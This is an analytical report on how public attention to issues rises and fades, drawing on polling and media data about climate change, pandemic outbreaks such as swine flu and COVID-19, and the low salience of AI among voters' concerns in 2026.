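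Overall, exposure to climate change was a poor predictor of how much coverage it received. Countries with high projected vulnerability had slightly less coverage than the others. From 2001 to 2009, climate change accounted for 0.91% of all articles in countries with Kyoto targets and 0.62% in those without. Coverage was especially high in countries that had targets and depended heavily on carbon. Australia, a large coal exporter, devoted 1.4% of its articles to the subject, the most of any country. India, one of the most vulnerable countries in the sample, devoted about a quarter to a third of 1%.

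Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the conflict that targets create. A government that has to cut emissions must decide who pays, and in an economy built on coal the losers are large companies and unions that fight back in public, which journalists report. Vulnerability is a forecast about 2030, so journalists have no particular reason to write about it today. Newsrooms in many of the most exposed countries also lack the money for specialist reporters.

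Exposure predicted more coverage among countries without targets, most of them developing nations. The more vulnerable of these had 1.5 times as much coverage as the less vulnerable, and those that had already suffered heavy damage had about 25% more. Among countries with targets, the more exposed had less coverage. The effect of danger on attention therefore depends on whether a country is already arguing about policy.

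Summits draw attention for related reasons. They bring heads of government together on a date that editors know in advance, and campaigners save their biggest efforts for them. In nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021, a UN climate summit raised the share of articles mentioning climate change by 0.8 percentage points in its opening week, an increase equal to about half the normal share. A heatwave raised it by 0.2 points.

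The heatwave effect is weak partly because of how journalists wrote about heat. German papers covered hot weather heavily in all three decades, but most of those articles didn't mention climate change. Heatwaves produced no measurable increase in climate coverage before about 2012, but they do now. Scientists have since learned to estimate how much warming has raised the odds of a particular event, which gives reporters a reason to mention climate change. This shift in coverage may also explain why Brulle and colleagues found no effect of weather up to 2010, while the British score jumped in 2026. A base rate from one decade can go out of date if journalists learn to connect events with their cause.

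*Climate change in news media across the globe* (Hase, Mahl and colleagues, 2021) compares 71,674 newspaper articles published in ten countries between 2006 and 2018. Attention tended to rise around political and scientific events and, less consistently, around events in wider society such as protests. Coverage was considerable but no longer growing over those 13 years. Earlier growth had come largely from a jump in late 2006, so a forecaster who extended that trend in 2009 would have overestimated coverage through 2018.

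Richer countries still covered the subject far more often, according to Climate Matters' *Comparing Coverage of Climate Change Across the Global North and South*, a blog post about the study. Newspapers in countries such as India and Thailand wrote more about what warming does to people, including rising seas and the spread of disease. So readers can get a fairly concrete picture of the danger even in a country with little coverage.

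### How party competition produced different paths

In 1989 climate change did not divide Americans by party. Carmichael (2017) uses a Gallup poll from that year to show that the partisan gap is recent. In the fall of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that average opinion barely moved, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

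In the early 2000s, most Republicans still agreed that human activity was the main cause of warming. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* gives more recent Gallup figures for this view of 90% among Democrats, 65% among independents and 28% among Republicans. In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, but only 6% of Republicans did.

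Researchers mostly agree that politicians caused this divide, in line with Zaller's account of elite cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that few people can judge climate science for themselves, so they follow their party. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, which conservatives also tend to doubt. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians rarely discuss.

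Researchers disagree more about whose messages mattered. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Democrats' messages were at least as important as those of Republican politicians and the companies that paid to spread doubt. They built a measure of climate skepticism from nearly 200 polls between 1986 and 2014 and used software to code the positions that politicians took in news stories. Skepticism, including among Republicans, followed messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. In their account, Republican voters learned that climate change was a Democratic cause and backed away from it. Their experiment on 3,000 Americans gives some support for a causal reading, though the participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and weren't a random sample.

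This seems to contradict Brulle and colleagues, who found that statements by Democrats raised concern. Both findings can be true if those statements raised concern among Democrats more than they lowered it among Republicans, so that average concern rose while the parties moved apart. The risk for anyone trying to raise an issue's salience is that one party's enthusiasm can increase attention in the short run but lose the support of half the electorate later.

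In much of Europe the pressure came instead from Green parties, which competed for voters that the main center-left parties needed. This gave other parties a reason to adopt the issue rather than oppose it. Britain's Conservatives adopted it without a strong Green rival. David Cameron used the environment to change his party's image after 2005, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. In Australia, where coal matters more and the main parties disagreed on climate policy, a carbon price took effect in 2012 and a new government repealed it two years later.

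Political institutions also affect how long attention lasts. *The Institutionalization of Environmental Attention in the United States and Denmark* (2009), by Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Michelle Wolfe, compares the two countries. In the United States, many bodies can take up an issue, including congressional committees and federal agencies, and some keep working on it after the public has moved on. Danish politics runs mainly through parliament and its parties, so attention to the environment depended more on whether a party could gain by raising it. The study covers the attention of politicians, not voters, and American committees can hold hearings for years without passing anything.

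Governments often passed climate laws when the issue's salience was already falling or had never been high. Britain passed its climate act in November 2008, when the economy was the country's top concern. The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, passed in August 2022, when very few people named climate change as the most important problem. No Republican voted for it, and much of it was undone after the next change of government.

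### Lags by country

The table's starting point is 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. The first peaks are in concern about the environment as a whole.

| Place | First peak | Lag | Highest or latest peak | Lag | Most recent position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
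| Britain | Summer 1989 | 10 years | November 2021 | 42 years | 13% in August 2026, after 5% in April |
| Germany | Late 1980s | About 9 years | September 2019 | 40 years | Behind migration and the economy in 2025 |
| Australia | Around the 1990 election | 11 years | 2019, after an earlier peak in 2006 | 40 years | About half favored costly action in 2025 |
| United States | About 1989 | 10 years | 2007, on worry | 28 years | 1% in September 2026 |
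| European Union | Question not yet in use | – | 2019 to 2021 | 40 to 42 years | Behind war, security and immigration in 2025 |

The first lags would shrink to a year or two if they were counted instead from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun. Either starting date is reasonable. Charney's panel was warning other experts, while Hansen was speaking to the public, and a forecaster has to decide which is more like the warnings about AI so far.

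The first peaks all fall within about two years of each other, and the later ones cluster too. The five countries shared the same films, summits, strikes and recessions, so the table is evidence of about three independent waves rather than five separate national records. In Britain the gaps between peaks were 17 and 15 years.

The choice of threshold matters even more. On Ipsos' question, at least 10% of Britons named the environment at several of these peaks and again in August 2026. On Gallup's open question, fewer than 10% of Americans named it in either 2007 or 2019–21, although worry about global warming had climbed to 41% by 2007.

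## How outbreaks put pandemic preparedness on the agenda

A new disease can reach a country and start killing people within weeks, so it can rise in polls of public concern much faster than climate change has. But attention to an outbreak is different from attention to preparing for the next one. During an outbreak, people want to know whether they will get sick and what the government is doing about it. Preparation means paying for laboratories, stockpiles and spare hospital beds years before anyone needs them.

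Most-important-problem surveys don't separate fear of an outbreak from support for preparedness. Gallup and Ipsos each have a category for disease but none for preparedness, so they count someone who wants the country to be ready for the next virus with someone who is afraid of the current one. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Bank (2015) asked about readiness in a survey of 600 people in each of five countries, but one poll can't show a trend.

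### Worry without salience

Pollsters have measured Americans' concern about catching a disease in much the same way since 2003. The Pew Research Center (2014) lists the share who were worried that they or someone in their family would be exposed:

| Disease | Date | Very worried | Somewhat worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | May 2003 | 12% | 23% |
| Bird flu | November 2005 | 11% | 27% |
| Staph infection | October 2007 | 12% | 32% |
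| Swine flu (H1N1) | May 2009 | 8% | 28% |
| Swine flu (H1N1) | August 2009 | 10% | 35% |
| Ebola | October 2014 | 11% | 21% |

The share of people who were very worried barely differed between SARS and swine flu, although SARS killed no Americans and swine flu killed about 12,000 in a year. Answers to this question are a poor measure of an outbreak's size and an even worse measure of its salience.

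Ebola shows most clearly the gap between worrying about an outbreak and considering it a top national problem. Ipsos (2014) found that 77% of respondents across 24 countries were concerned that the virus might reach their own country. In October, while dozens of Americans were in quarantine after contact with the first patient diagnosed in the United States, Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* (2014) reported that 5% of Americans named Ebola as the country's most important problem. A month later, 2% did (Gallup). The midterm elections, in which candidates had argued about travel bans, took place between the two polls. New American cases also dwindled, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the drop.

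British figures are similar. Ipsos (2009) found that 1% of Britons named swine or bird flu as an important issue in October 2009, as the autumn wave of swine flu was building. In Ipsos' *Health Security Survey for the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, conducted before COVID-19, 71% of both Britons and Germans said they were concerned about the spread of infectious diseases, which put disease roughly level with war. In February 2020, with the coronavirus already in Britain, 5% of Britons named pandemic disease as an issue.

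### Swine flu: news coverage peaked months before deaths

*Pandemic Public Health Paradox* (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016) compared infections, deaths, news coverage and public attitudes in five European countries during the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic. In all five, news coverage peaked in the 18th week of 2009, when the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its alert level twice in three days. Deaths peaked 26 to 32 weeks later, during a second, larger wave that got relatively little coverage.

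| Country | Peak in news (week of 2009) | Peak in deaths (week of 2009) | Thought they were unlikely to catch it, late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18 | 44–46 | About 50% |
| Czech Republic | 18 | 49 | 61% |
| Denmark | 18 | 47 and 50 | 58% |
| Germany | 18 | 46–50 | 69% |
| Spain | 18 | 48 | 49% |

Reintjes and colleagues suggest that people judged the risk by the news instead of by the epidemic, which may explain why so few got vaccinated. In late November, 66% of Spaniards and 62% of Germans said they were unlikely to get the vaccine.

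The evidence for that last step is weak. The data on attitudes come from a single survey, so they can't show whether perceived risk fell when coverage did. Most Europeans never caught swine flu, so people who thought they were unlikely to catch it were usually right. Google searches about flu in Germany and Spain followed the epidemic fairly closely, which suggests that people noticed when the virus was near them.

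American evidence from May 2009 is similarly mixed. *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior* found that people thought infection increasingly likely as the virus spread that month, but as news coverage declined, they looked for less information and became less interested in drugs and vaccines.

News coverage did not peak early in every country. *Lattice Model for Influenza Spreading with Spontaneous Behavioral Changes* analyzed four leading Italian newspapers and found that coverage was concentrated in a few weeks around the peak of the epidemic. In the Netherlands, coverage peaked five times between April and November, according to *Comparison of five influenza surveillance systems during the 2009 pandemic*.

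Shih, Wijaya and Brossard (2008) found that The New York Times's coverage of mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu rose with events such as new cases and government action. Each disease had a different attention cycle, so a forecaster can't assume that coverage of the next epidemic will follow the pattern of the last. Reporters consistently wrote about what officials were doing and what the consequences might be, but their other angles varied by disease. Ho, Brossard and Scheufele, in *The polls-trends*, found that Americans' attention to news about such diseases also depended on events.

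### COVID-19 in the polls

COVID-19 was the first of these outbreaks known to have crossed 10% in a most-important-problem survey. In the United States, the share of people naming it rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in the first half of April. Over the previous two decades, Gallup had recorded clearly higher figures only for the economy, which reached 58% in November 2008, while terrorism had reached 46% a month after the September 11 attacks.

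In Britain the share rose by 80 points in two months, to 85%, the largest jump since the series began in 1974 (Ipsos, 2020). Ipsos switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews that month, but that can't account for much of the rise.

Other issues received less attention, as the competition model of attention predicts. Between February and April, mentions of climate change in Britain fell from 25% to 9%, crime from 19% to 6% and Brexit from 39% to 26%. In the United States, mentions of immigration fell from an average of 18% in 2019 to 1% in July 2020.

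The table combines Gallup's American figures with Ipsos' British ones. Gallup records fewer answers per person, so the levels aren't comparable, but the timing is.

| Month | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | – | 5% |
| March 2020 | 13% | – |
| April 2020 | 45% | 85% |
| June 2020 | 20% | 72% |
| July 2020 | 30% | 75% |
| August 2020 | 35% | – |
| March 2021 | 25% | – |
| April 2021 | 20% | 49% |
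| May 2021 | 15% | – |
| June 2021 | 8% | – |
| July 2021 | 12% | – |
| December 2021 | – | 62% |
| January 2022 | 20% | 42% |
| February 2022 | 13% | – |
| March 2022 | 3% | 16% |
| April 2022 | – | 9% |

The share of Americans naming COVID-19 fell to 20% in June 2020 partly because concern about race relations displaced it. George Floyd's murder had set off nationwide protests, and mentions of race relations rose from 1% to 19% (Gallup). In Britain, mentions of race relations rose by 22 points, but 72% of people still named COVID-19 (Ipsos MORI, 2020), perhaps because Ipsos prompts people to name further issues after their first answer.

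Eurobarometer's list of issues includes health but not pandemics. The share of EU citizens who chose health rose from about 22% in summer 2020 to 38% in February and March 2021, then fell back to 22% that June and July. The European Commission did not run a comparable round in spring 2020, so the survey probably missed an earlier peak.

### How fast COVID-19 faded

The half-life depends on whether one measures a single wave of infections or the whole pandemic.

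Within a wave, attention faded quickly. The share of Americans mentioning COVID-19 fell from 20% in January 2022 to 3% in March, a half-life of about three weeks. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) shows mentions of inflation rising from 8% to 17% over the same months. The fall in COVID-19 mentions from 25% to 8% in spring 2021, as people got vaccinated, implies a half-life of about eight weeks. In Britain, LondonLovesBusiness' *Coronavirus returns as Britons' top concern before Christmas* (2022) reports that the Omicron variant pushed mentions of COVID-19 from under 30% in November 2021 to about 60% in December. They had dropped to 9% by April (Ipsos (2022)), a half-life of about six weeks.

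Fitting the decay formula to every reading from April 2020 on gives a half-life for the pandemic as a whole of about 10 months from the twelve American readings and about 11 months from the eight British ones. The fit uses a baseline of zero because, in every month from April to October 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named disease (Gallup). Leaving out the final reading in each series raises both half-lives to about 15 months, so the estimates are sensitive to how the pandemic ended.

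Surveys that used lists of issues give similar numbers:

- Research!America found that 52% of Americans chose COVID-19 as one of the three most serious issues in 2022 and 20% in 2023, a half-life of roughly nine months.
- In a monthly Ipsos survey of nearly 20,000 adults in many countries, the share calling COVID-19 a chief worry fell from 50% in January 2021 to 12% around September 2022, according to a chart by Statista (2022). That gives about ten months.

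Ten months is shorter than the 15 or so that opinion on nuclear power took to move halfway back after Chernobyl. But unlike a reactor accident, the pandemic kept producing new events, as new variants revived attention each time it faded. COVID-19 therefore stayed above 10% in almost every American reading for two years, longer than anyone would have calculated from a three-week half-life. For a hazard that recurs, forecasters need to estimate how often new waves will come as well as how fast each one fades.

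### How quickly the parties divided

In April 2020, American Democrats and Republicans named COVID-19 about equally often. By July, 38% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic named it, up 14 points since early June, while the Republican share hardly moved. In April 2021, the Democratic share was 27% and the Republican share was 13% (Gallup, 2021).

The partisan gap opened within about three months, whereas climate change took most of a decade to divide the parties. Leaders gave voters clear cues. President Donald Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, but by mid-April he was calling on three states with Democratic governors to lift restrictions.

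British leaders disagreed less, with Labour mostly supporting the government's lockdowns. In April 2020, COVID-19 was by far the top issue in every group Ipsos examined. Two years later, 11% of Labour supporters and 6% of Conservative supporters named it as an issue, a gap small enough to be partly due to chance.

In South Korea, politicians clashed early in a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The government refused at first to name the hospitals where people had caught the virus. The opposition mayor of Seoul criticized the government's handling of the outbreak at a late-night press conference, and President Park Geun-hye's approval rating fell. In April 2020, under a different president, the ruling party campaigned on its response to COVID-19 and won a large majority. A salient outbreak can evidently help or hurt a government, depending on how well voters think the government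 is handling it.

### Panic and neglect

Public health officials often describe pandemic politics as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back when the public loses interest.

American spending on pandemic preparedness has broadly followed outbreaks. Congress approved one-time emergency funding of about $6 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was in the news, nearly $8 billion for swine flu in 2009, and more than $5 billion for Ebola in December 2014. Meanwhile, the main regular grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies shrank from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million by 2020, before accounting for inflation.

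In March 2022, the month Gallup's figure fell to 3%, congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 from a spending bill. The two may be linked, but the immediate dispute was over which other funds to cut to pay for it, and much of the money was for current treatments and vaccines rather than preparing for the next pandemic.

After outbreaks, budgets shrank more readily than institutions disappeared, so "neglect" is too strong a word for what followed. Bird flu killed no Americans in 2005 or 2006, yet it led Congress to create the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which later paid for much of the work on COVID-19 vaccines. In Europe, SARS helped persuade governments to set up a joint disease-control center, which opened in Stockholm in 2005. Both agencies outlasted the attention that led to their creation, as Downs said such agencies would.

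### The Pandemic Agreement

Treaties take longer than emergency bills. In March 2021 more than 20 heads of government called for an international treaty on pandemics, but WHO member states did not adopt the legally binding Pandemic Agreement until May 20, 2025. By then COVID-19 had been a minor issue in American polls for three years, and the United States had left the negotiations.

The agreement still isn't in force. Governments postponed its hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines, tests and drugs they get in return. They missed their original deadline of May 2026 for adopting the annex. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt it, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement.

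Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that a round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus on which pathogens the PABS system should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, or which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In September, one of the accord's original architects warned about delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

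The November round went better. A Brazilian ambassador described considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and governments recommitted to finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on these issues by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

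Negotiators kept working long after voters stopped thinking about pandemics, which is evidence against a simple cycle of panic and neglect. But the part they haven't finished would require rich countries and drug companies to make concessions, and leaders gain little at home from agreeing to these while the issue isn't salient.

### What SARS and MERS left behind in East Asia

East Asia is the usual counterexample to the cycle of panic and neglect. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. The following year, the government set up a national command center for health emergencies and gave itself stronger legal powers over outbreaks. It activated its epidemic command center for COVID-19 on January 20, 2020, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. Taiwan had seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of that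 year.

South Korea had 186 MERS cases and 38 deaths in 2015. Within two months, parliament amended the infectious-disease law to let health officials trace contacts through phone-location and payment records. Another change let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. In February 2020, they approved the first commercial COVID-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case.

South Korea had only a handful of SARS cases and no deaths, and it founded a disease-control agency in 2004, but that agency handled MERS badly. The MERS deaths in South Korea seem to have done more than SARS to change the agency's powers and habits.

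After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the government created a national public health agency in 2004. The agency survived, but Canada had more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. New Zealand, which had no SARS deaths, had 25 COVID-19 deaths in the same period. Taiwan and New Zealand are both islands that closed their borders early, which may explain their results as well as any institution does. There is good evidence that a brief peak in attention can leave lasting institutions, but much weaker evidence that those institutions then work.

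### Lags by country

The table counts time from the first confirmed case in each place. The dates for Taiwan and South Korea are based on the course of the outbreaks, because no comparable polling series covers either place.

| Place and outbreak | Time to peak attention | Highest measured salience | Lasting institution or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, SARS | About 2 months | – | Command center, 2004 |
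| Britain, swine flu | Less than 1 week (news) | 1% in October 2009 | – |
| United States, Ebola | About 2 weeks | 5% | Mostly emergency money |
| South Korea, MERS | About 1 month | – | Contact-tracing powers, 2015 |
| United States, COVID-19 | Under 3 months | 45% | – |
| Britain, COVID-19 | About 2 months | 85% | Health Security Agency, 2021 |
| European Union, COVID-19 | About 13 months, or earlier if Eurobarometer missed the peak | 38%, for health | Emergency preparedness authority, 2021 |

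These lags are far shorter than those for nuclear power or climate change, mainly because the count starts late. Scientists had warned for decades that a severe pandemic was likely. The lag to the 2020 peak in the United States is 15 years if the count starts with the bird flu scare of 2005, when the government published a national pandemic strategy.

The short lags help a forecaster only after a disease has arrived, and even then most outbreaks reach only low percentages in polls. COVID-19 accounts for every known crossing of 10% in the table, and it reached Europe and North America within weeks, so those crossings amount to one event.

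## Where AI ranks among public concerns in late 2026

In September 2026, 1% of Americans named "advancement of computers/technology" when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. AI has hardly moved on this question despite years in the news, whereas COVID-19 went from a minor worry to the answer given by 45% of Americans in about two months. In October, 35% told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. This doesn't conflict with Gallup's 1%, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

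Only the United States and Britain have recent polling on AI's salience that can be compared with polling on other issues. In most other countries, pollsters have measured concern about AI instead.

### The United States

Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults by telephone each month, so a score of 1% represents 5 to 15 people. One or two respondents can change a month's reported score from 1% to less than 0.5%.

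AI also ranks low when people choose from a list of issues, which suggests that its low rank in open questions isn't mainly due to people failing to think of it. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey for a political news company, asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. When Puck (2026) repeated the question in July, both figures were 2%. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI first.

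People therefore put AI first about as rarely when they choose from a list as when they answer an open question. The comparison is rough, since Gallup interviews all adults and accepts more than one answer. Still, AI differs from the cost of living in Britain, which scores far higher on a list than on an open question.

AI scores much higher in polls that let people pick more than one issue. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% of the 1,119 adults in the AP-NORC poll counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, followed by the cost of living at 84%, health care at 69%, the war with Iran at 64% and AI at 35%. These shares add up to 337%, so respondents picked more than three of the five issues on average.

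| Survey, 2026 | What people were asked | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Most important problem, open question | 1% | Government and poor leadership, 30% |
| Navigator Research, May | Top two priorities for Congress, from a list | 2% | Inflation and cost of living, 30% |
| Puck, June | Two biggest issues facing the country, from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Puck, July | Same | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
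| AP-NORC, October | Whether each issue is among the most important for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

Ratings like AP-NORC's also rise and fall with people's excitement about an election. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that people backing Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than people backing Republicans to be extremely motivated to vote. Some of AI's 35% may come from voters who would have called almost any issue important that autumn.

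I wouldn't dismiss the 35% entirely. It suggests that about a third of American adults already see AI as a political issue, so more people may be open to paying attention to it than Gallup's 1% implies. But there is fairly strong evidence that such ratings don't predict votes, and the 35% isn't comparable with a 10% threshold on Gallup's question.

Voters who care a great deal about AI may also not know which party's candidate to support. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found in a July survey that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, 37% sided with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans, leaving about a quarter who chose neither.

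Senior congressional staff seem to have judged the public's priorities about right. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer on AI.

Pollsters pay more attention to AI than their respondents do. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters an open question about the most important issue, then four questions about AI, covering its speed, its regulation, which party would handle it better and the best name for it. Headlines about such polls can make AI seem more important to voters than it is.

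### Does AI outrank guns, climate change and abortion?

Blue Rose Research, a polling and data firm that works for Democrats, has reported that AI outranks guns, climate change and abortion among voters' issues. This sounds like a breakthrough, since all three have shaped American elections for decades. The other surveys partly support it:

| Survey, 2026 | AI | Guns | Climate and environment | Abortion |
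|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | 1% | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Navigator Research, May, top two | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Puck, June, top two | 4% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Puck, July, top two | 4% | 2% | 6% | 2% |

AI ranks above guns in every row and above abortion in Puck's surveys, but it never ranks above climate change. Most of the gaps are one or two points, and the wording of the issues could explain some of them. Puck calls the gun issue "gun rights", which may discourage people who want stricter gun laws from choosing it, while Navigator calls it "gun violence", which may discourage people who don't.

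The order of issues could also depend on how a pollster scores importance. Suppose everyone ranks AI sixth out of 20 issues, while a tenth of voters rank abortion first and the rest rank it fifteenth. Abortion places above AI if the pollster counts first choices, but AI places above abortion if the pollster averages the ranks, because abortion's average is 13.6. Concern about AI seems broad but mild, so it would probably place higher in average rankings than in questions that ask for the most important problem.

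Even if the Blue Rose ranking is right, it doesn't show that many voters cared about AI in 2026. Few voters put guns, climate change or abortion first that year, so AI could pass them even if few people ranked it first. AI tied for tenth of 16 issues on Puck's June list and for fifteenth of 23 on Navigator's.

Rank is also a poor guide to political force. Guns and abortion each have a committed issue public, meaning a group of people who care strongly about the issue, and these groups can sway lawmakers even when few people name the issue in polls. The size of AI's issue public would help a forecaster more than AI's rank in predicting when politicians will start to fear voters on AI, but none of these surveys measures it.

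### Britain

AI was also a minor issue in Britain in January 2026, when 2% of respondents named it in the Ipsos Issues Index. Ipsos records more answers per person than Gallup, so 2% in Britain is, if anything, a weaker result than 1% in the United States.

The Office for National Statistics lets people tick as many issues as they like, so any AI figure from its list should be compared with AP-NORC's 35%. Comparing it with the Ipsos 2% would wrongly suggest that concern about AI had risen sharply.

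AI's salience in Britain was close to zero, even though most people were nervous about it and supported regulation. When Ipsos asked people in 31 countries in 2023 whether products using AI made them nervous, 65% of Britons said yes, among the highest shares of any country polled. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

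### Other countries

Gallup's 2025 study of 107 countries is the best source for comparing countries on a single question. The leading themes, by median share across countries, were the economy (23%), work (10%), politics and government (8%) and safety (7%). The economy came first in 71 countries. Gallup's summary gives no figure for AI, and with only 12 categories, a country where 3% named AI would look the same as one where nobody did.

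Regular national surveys don't fill the gap. Ipsos asks people each month what worries them in about 30 countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Australia, but its 2025 list of worries did not include AI. Eurobarometer also uses a fixed list, so Europeans can choose AI as a top issue only if the European Commission includes it. Germany's Politbarometer is better suited because respondents answer in their own words.

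Polls cover concern about AI much better than they cover its rank among other issues. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and India fell in between, and the median across the 25 countries was 34%.

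In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people online and warns that its samples in countries such as China, India and Brazil are more urban and better educated than the population. The Chinese figure probably overstates national enthusiasm, though hardly by enough to explain the 44-point gap with the United States.

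The table sets out what each country's evidence can support.

| Place | Salience of AI | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1%, Gallup, September 2026 | About half more concerned than excited, 2025 |
| Britain | 2%, Ipsos, January 2026 | 65% nervous, 2023 |
| Italy, Australia, Brazil | No comparable figure | About half more concerned than excited, 2025 |
| Germany, France, India | No comparable figure | Less than in Italy, more than in South Korea, 2025 |
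| Japan | No comparable figure | 23% nervous, the lowest of 31 countries, 2023 |
| South Korea | No comparable figure | 16% more concerned than excited, 2025 |
| China | No comparable figure | 83% saw more benefits than drawbacks, 2024 |

A special Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025 covered attitudes to AI at work across the European Union. More than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and 84% thought employers needed to manage AI carefully to protect workers' privacy. The same person can hold both views, and neither result shows how AI ranks against immigration or war as a public concern.

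Concern about AI varies threefold between rich democracies such as Italy and South Korea. Nothing suggests that the salience of AI varies with concern. Gallup conducted its 107-country study between March and October 2025, overlapping with Pew's survey, and the same ordinary themes dominated almost everywhere.

This doesn't prove that concern and salience are unrelated. When salience is only 1% or 2%, it can barely vary, so it couldn't track concern even if concern were a cause of it. A relationship might appear only once something raises AI's salience. A country where half the population is already uneasy could then react more strongly than one where a sixth is. The opposite is also possible, since polls after Chernobyl shifted most in some of the countries where people had not yet made up their minds.

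The trend in the United States matches the comparison between countries. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. A year later, Gallup's technology category was still at 1%.

The concerns that AI would have to displace also differ by country. In Gallup's study, Americans named politics more often than any other problem, and Axios notes that only eight other countries did the same. Gallup found that people who distrust their institutions are more likely to call politics the biggest problem. In September 2026, "government/poor leadership" accounted for 30% of American answers, more than any economic category. Concern about a scandal over how officials handled an AI system might easily be counted in that category. In most of the world the main competing concerns are prices and jobs. Gallup found that many people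 who named work were unhappy with its quality and stability as well as with unemployment, and people whose jobs AI had made worse would fit that group well.

### Which harms people name

The ranking of AI harms depends on the options pollsters offer, but lost jobs came near the top in two American polls. The early 2026 poll put electricity costs first, blackouts second and lost jobs third. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 asked about each harm separately. It found that 77% of Americans worried that rivals abroad could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the energy it uses.

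Worry about jobs is also the AI concern most likely to be counted under another category of the most-important-problem question. The possible undercount is small for now. In September 2026, 1% of Americans named unemployment or jobs as the top problem, so even if all of them had AI in mind, adding them to the technology category would bring the total to about 2%. The jobs figure was 3% in March and June, and adding that would still leave AI far below 10%.

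Complaints about energy bills might hide more concern about AI. In the Puck survey, 78% of likely voters thought that data centers strained the local power grid. In Navigator's May survey, 16% named utilities as one of the two costs that troubled them most, behind groceries, gasoline, health care, taxes and housing. That is eight times the share who chose AI as a priority for Congress. But utility bills rise for many reasons, and a voter angry about the bill will probably tell a pollster that the problem is the cost of living.

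Concern about AI harming children shows up mainly in support for rules. In the Puck survey, 68% supported a law to keep people under 16 from using AI and 18% opposed it. Few policies in American polling lead by 50 points, and parents can have a view on this one without understanding the technology. The pollsters didn't ask why people supported the law, so some may have been thinking of cheating at school.

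People also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In the same survey, 43% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity and 36% thought the reverse. They were evenly divided about their own lives, with 30% expecting AI to make things worse, 28% expecting it to make things better, and 25% expecting no effect. Some 46% already used AI often or sometimes. This helps explain how concern can be widespread without becoming a priority, since the harm most people have in mind is happening to somebody else or hasn't happened yet.

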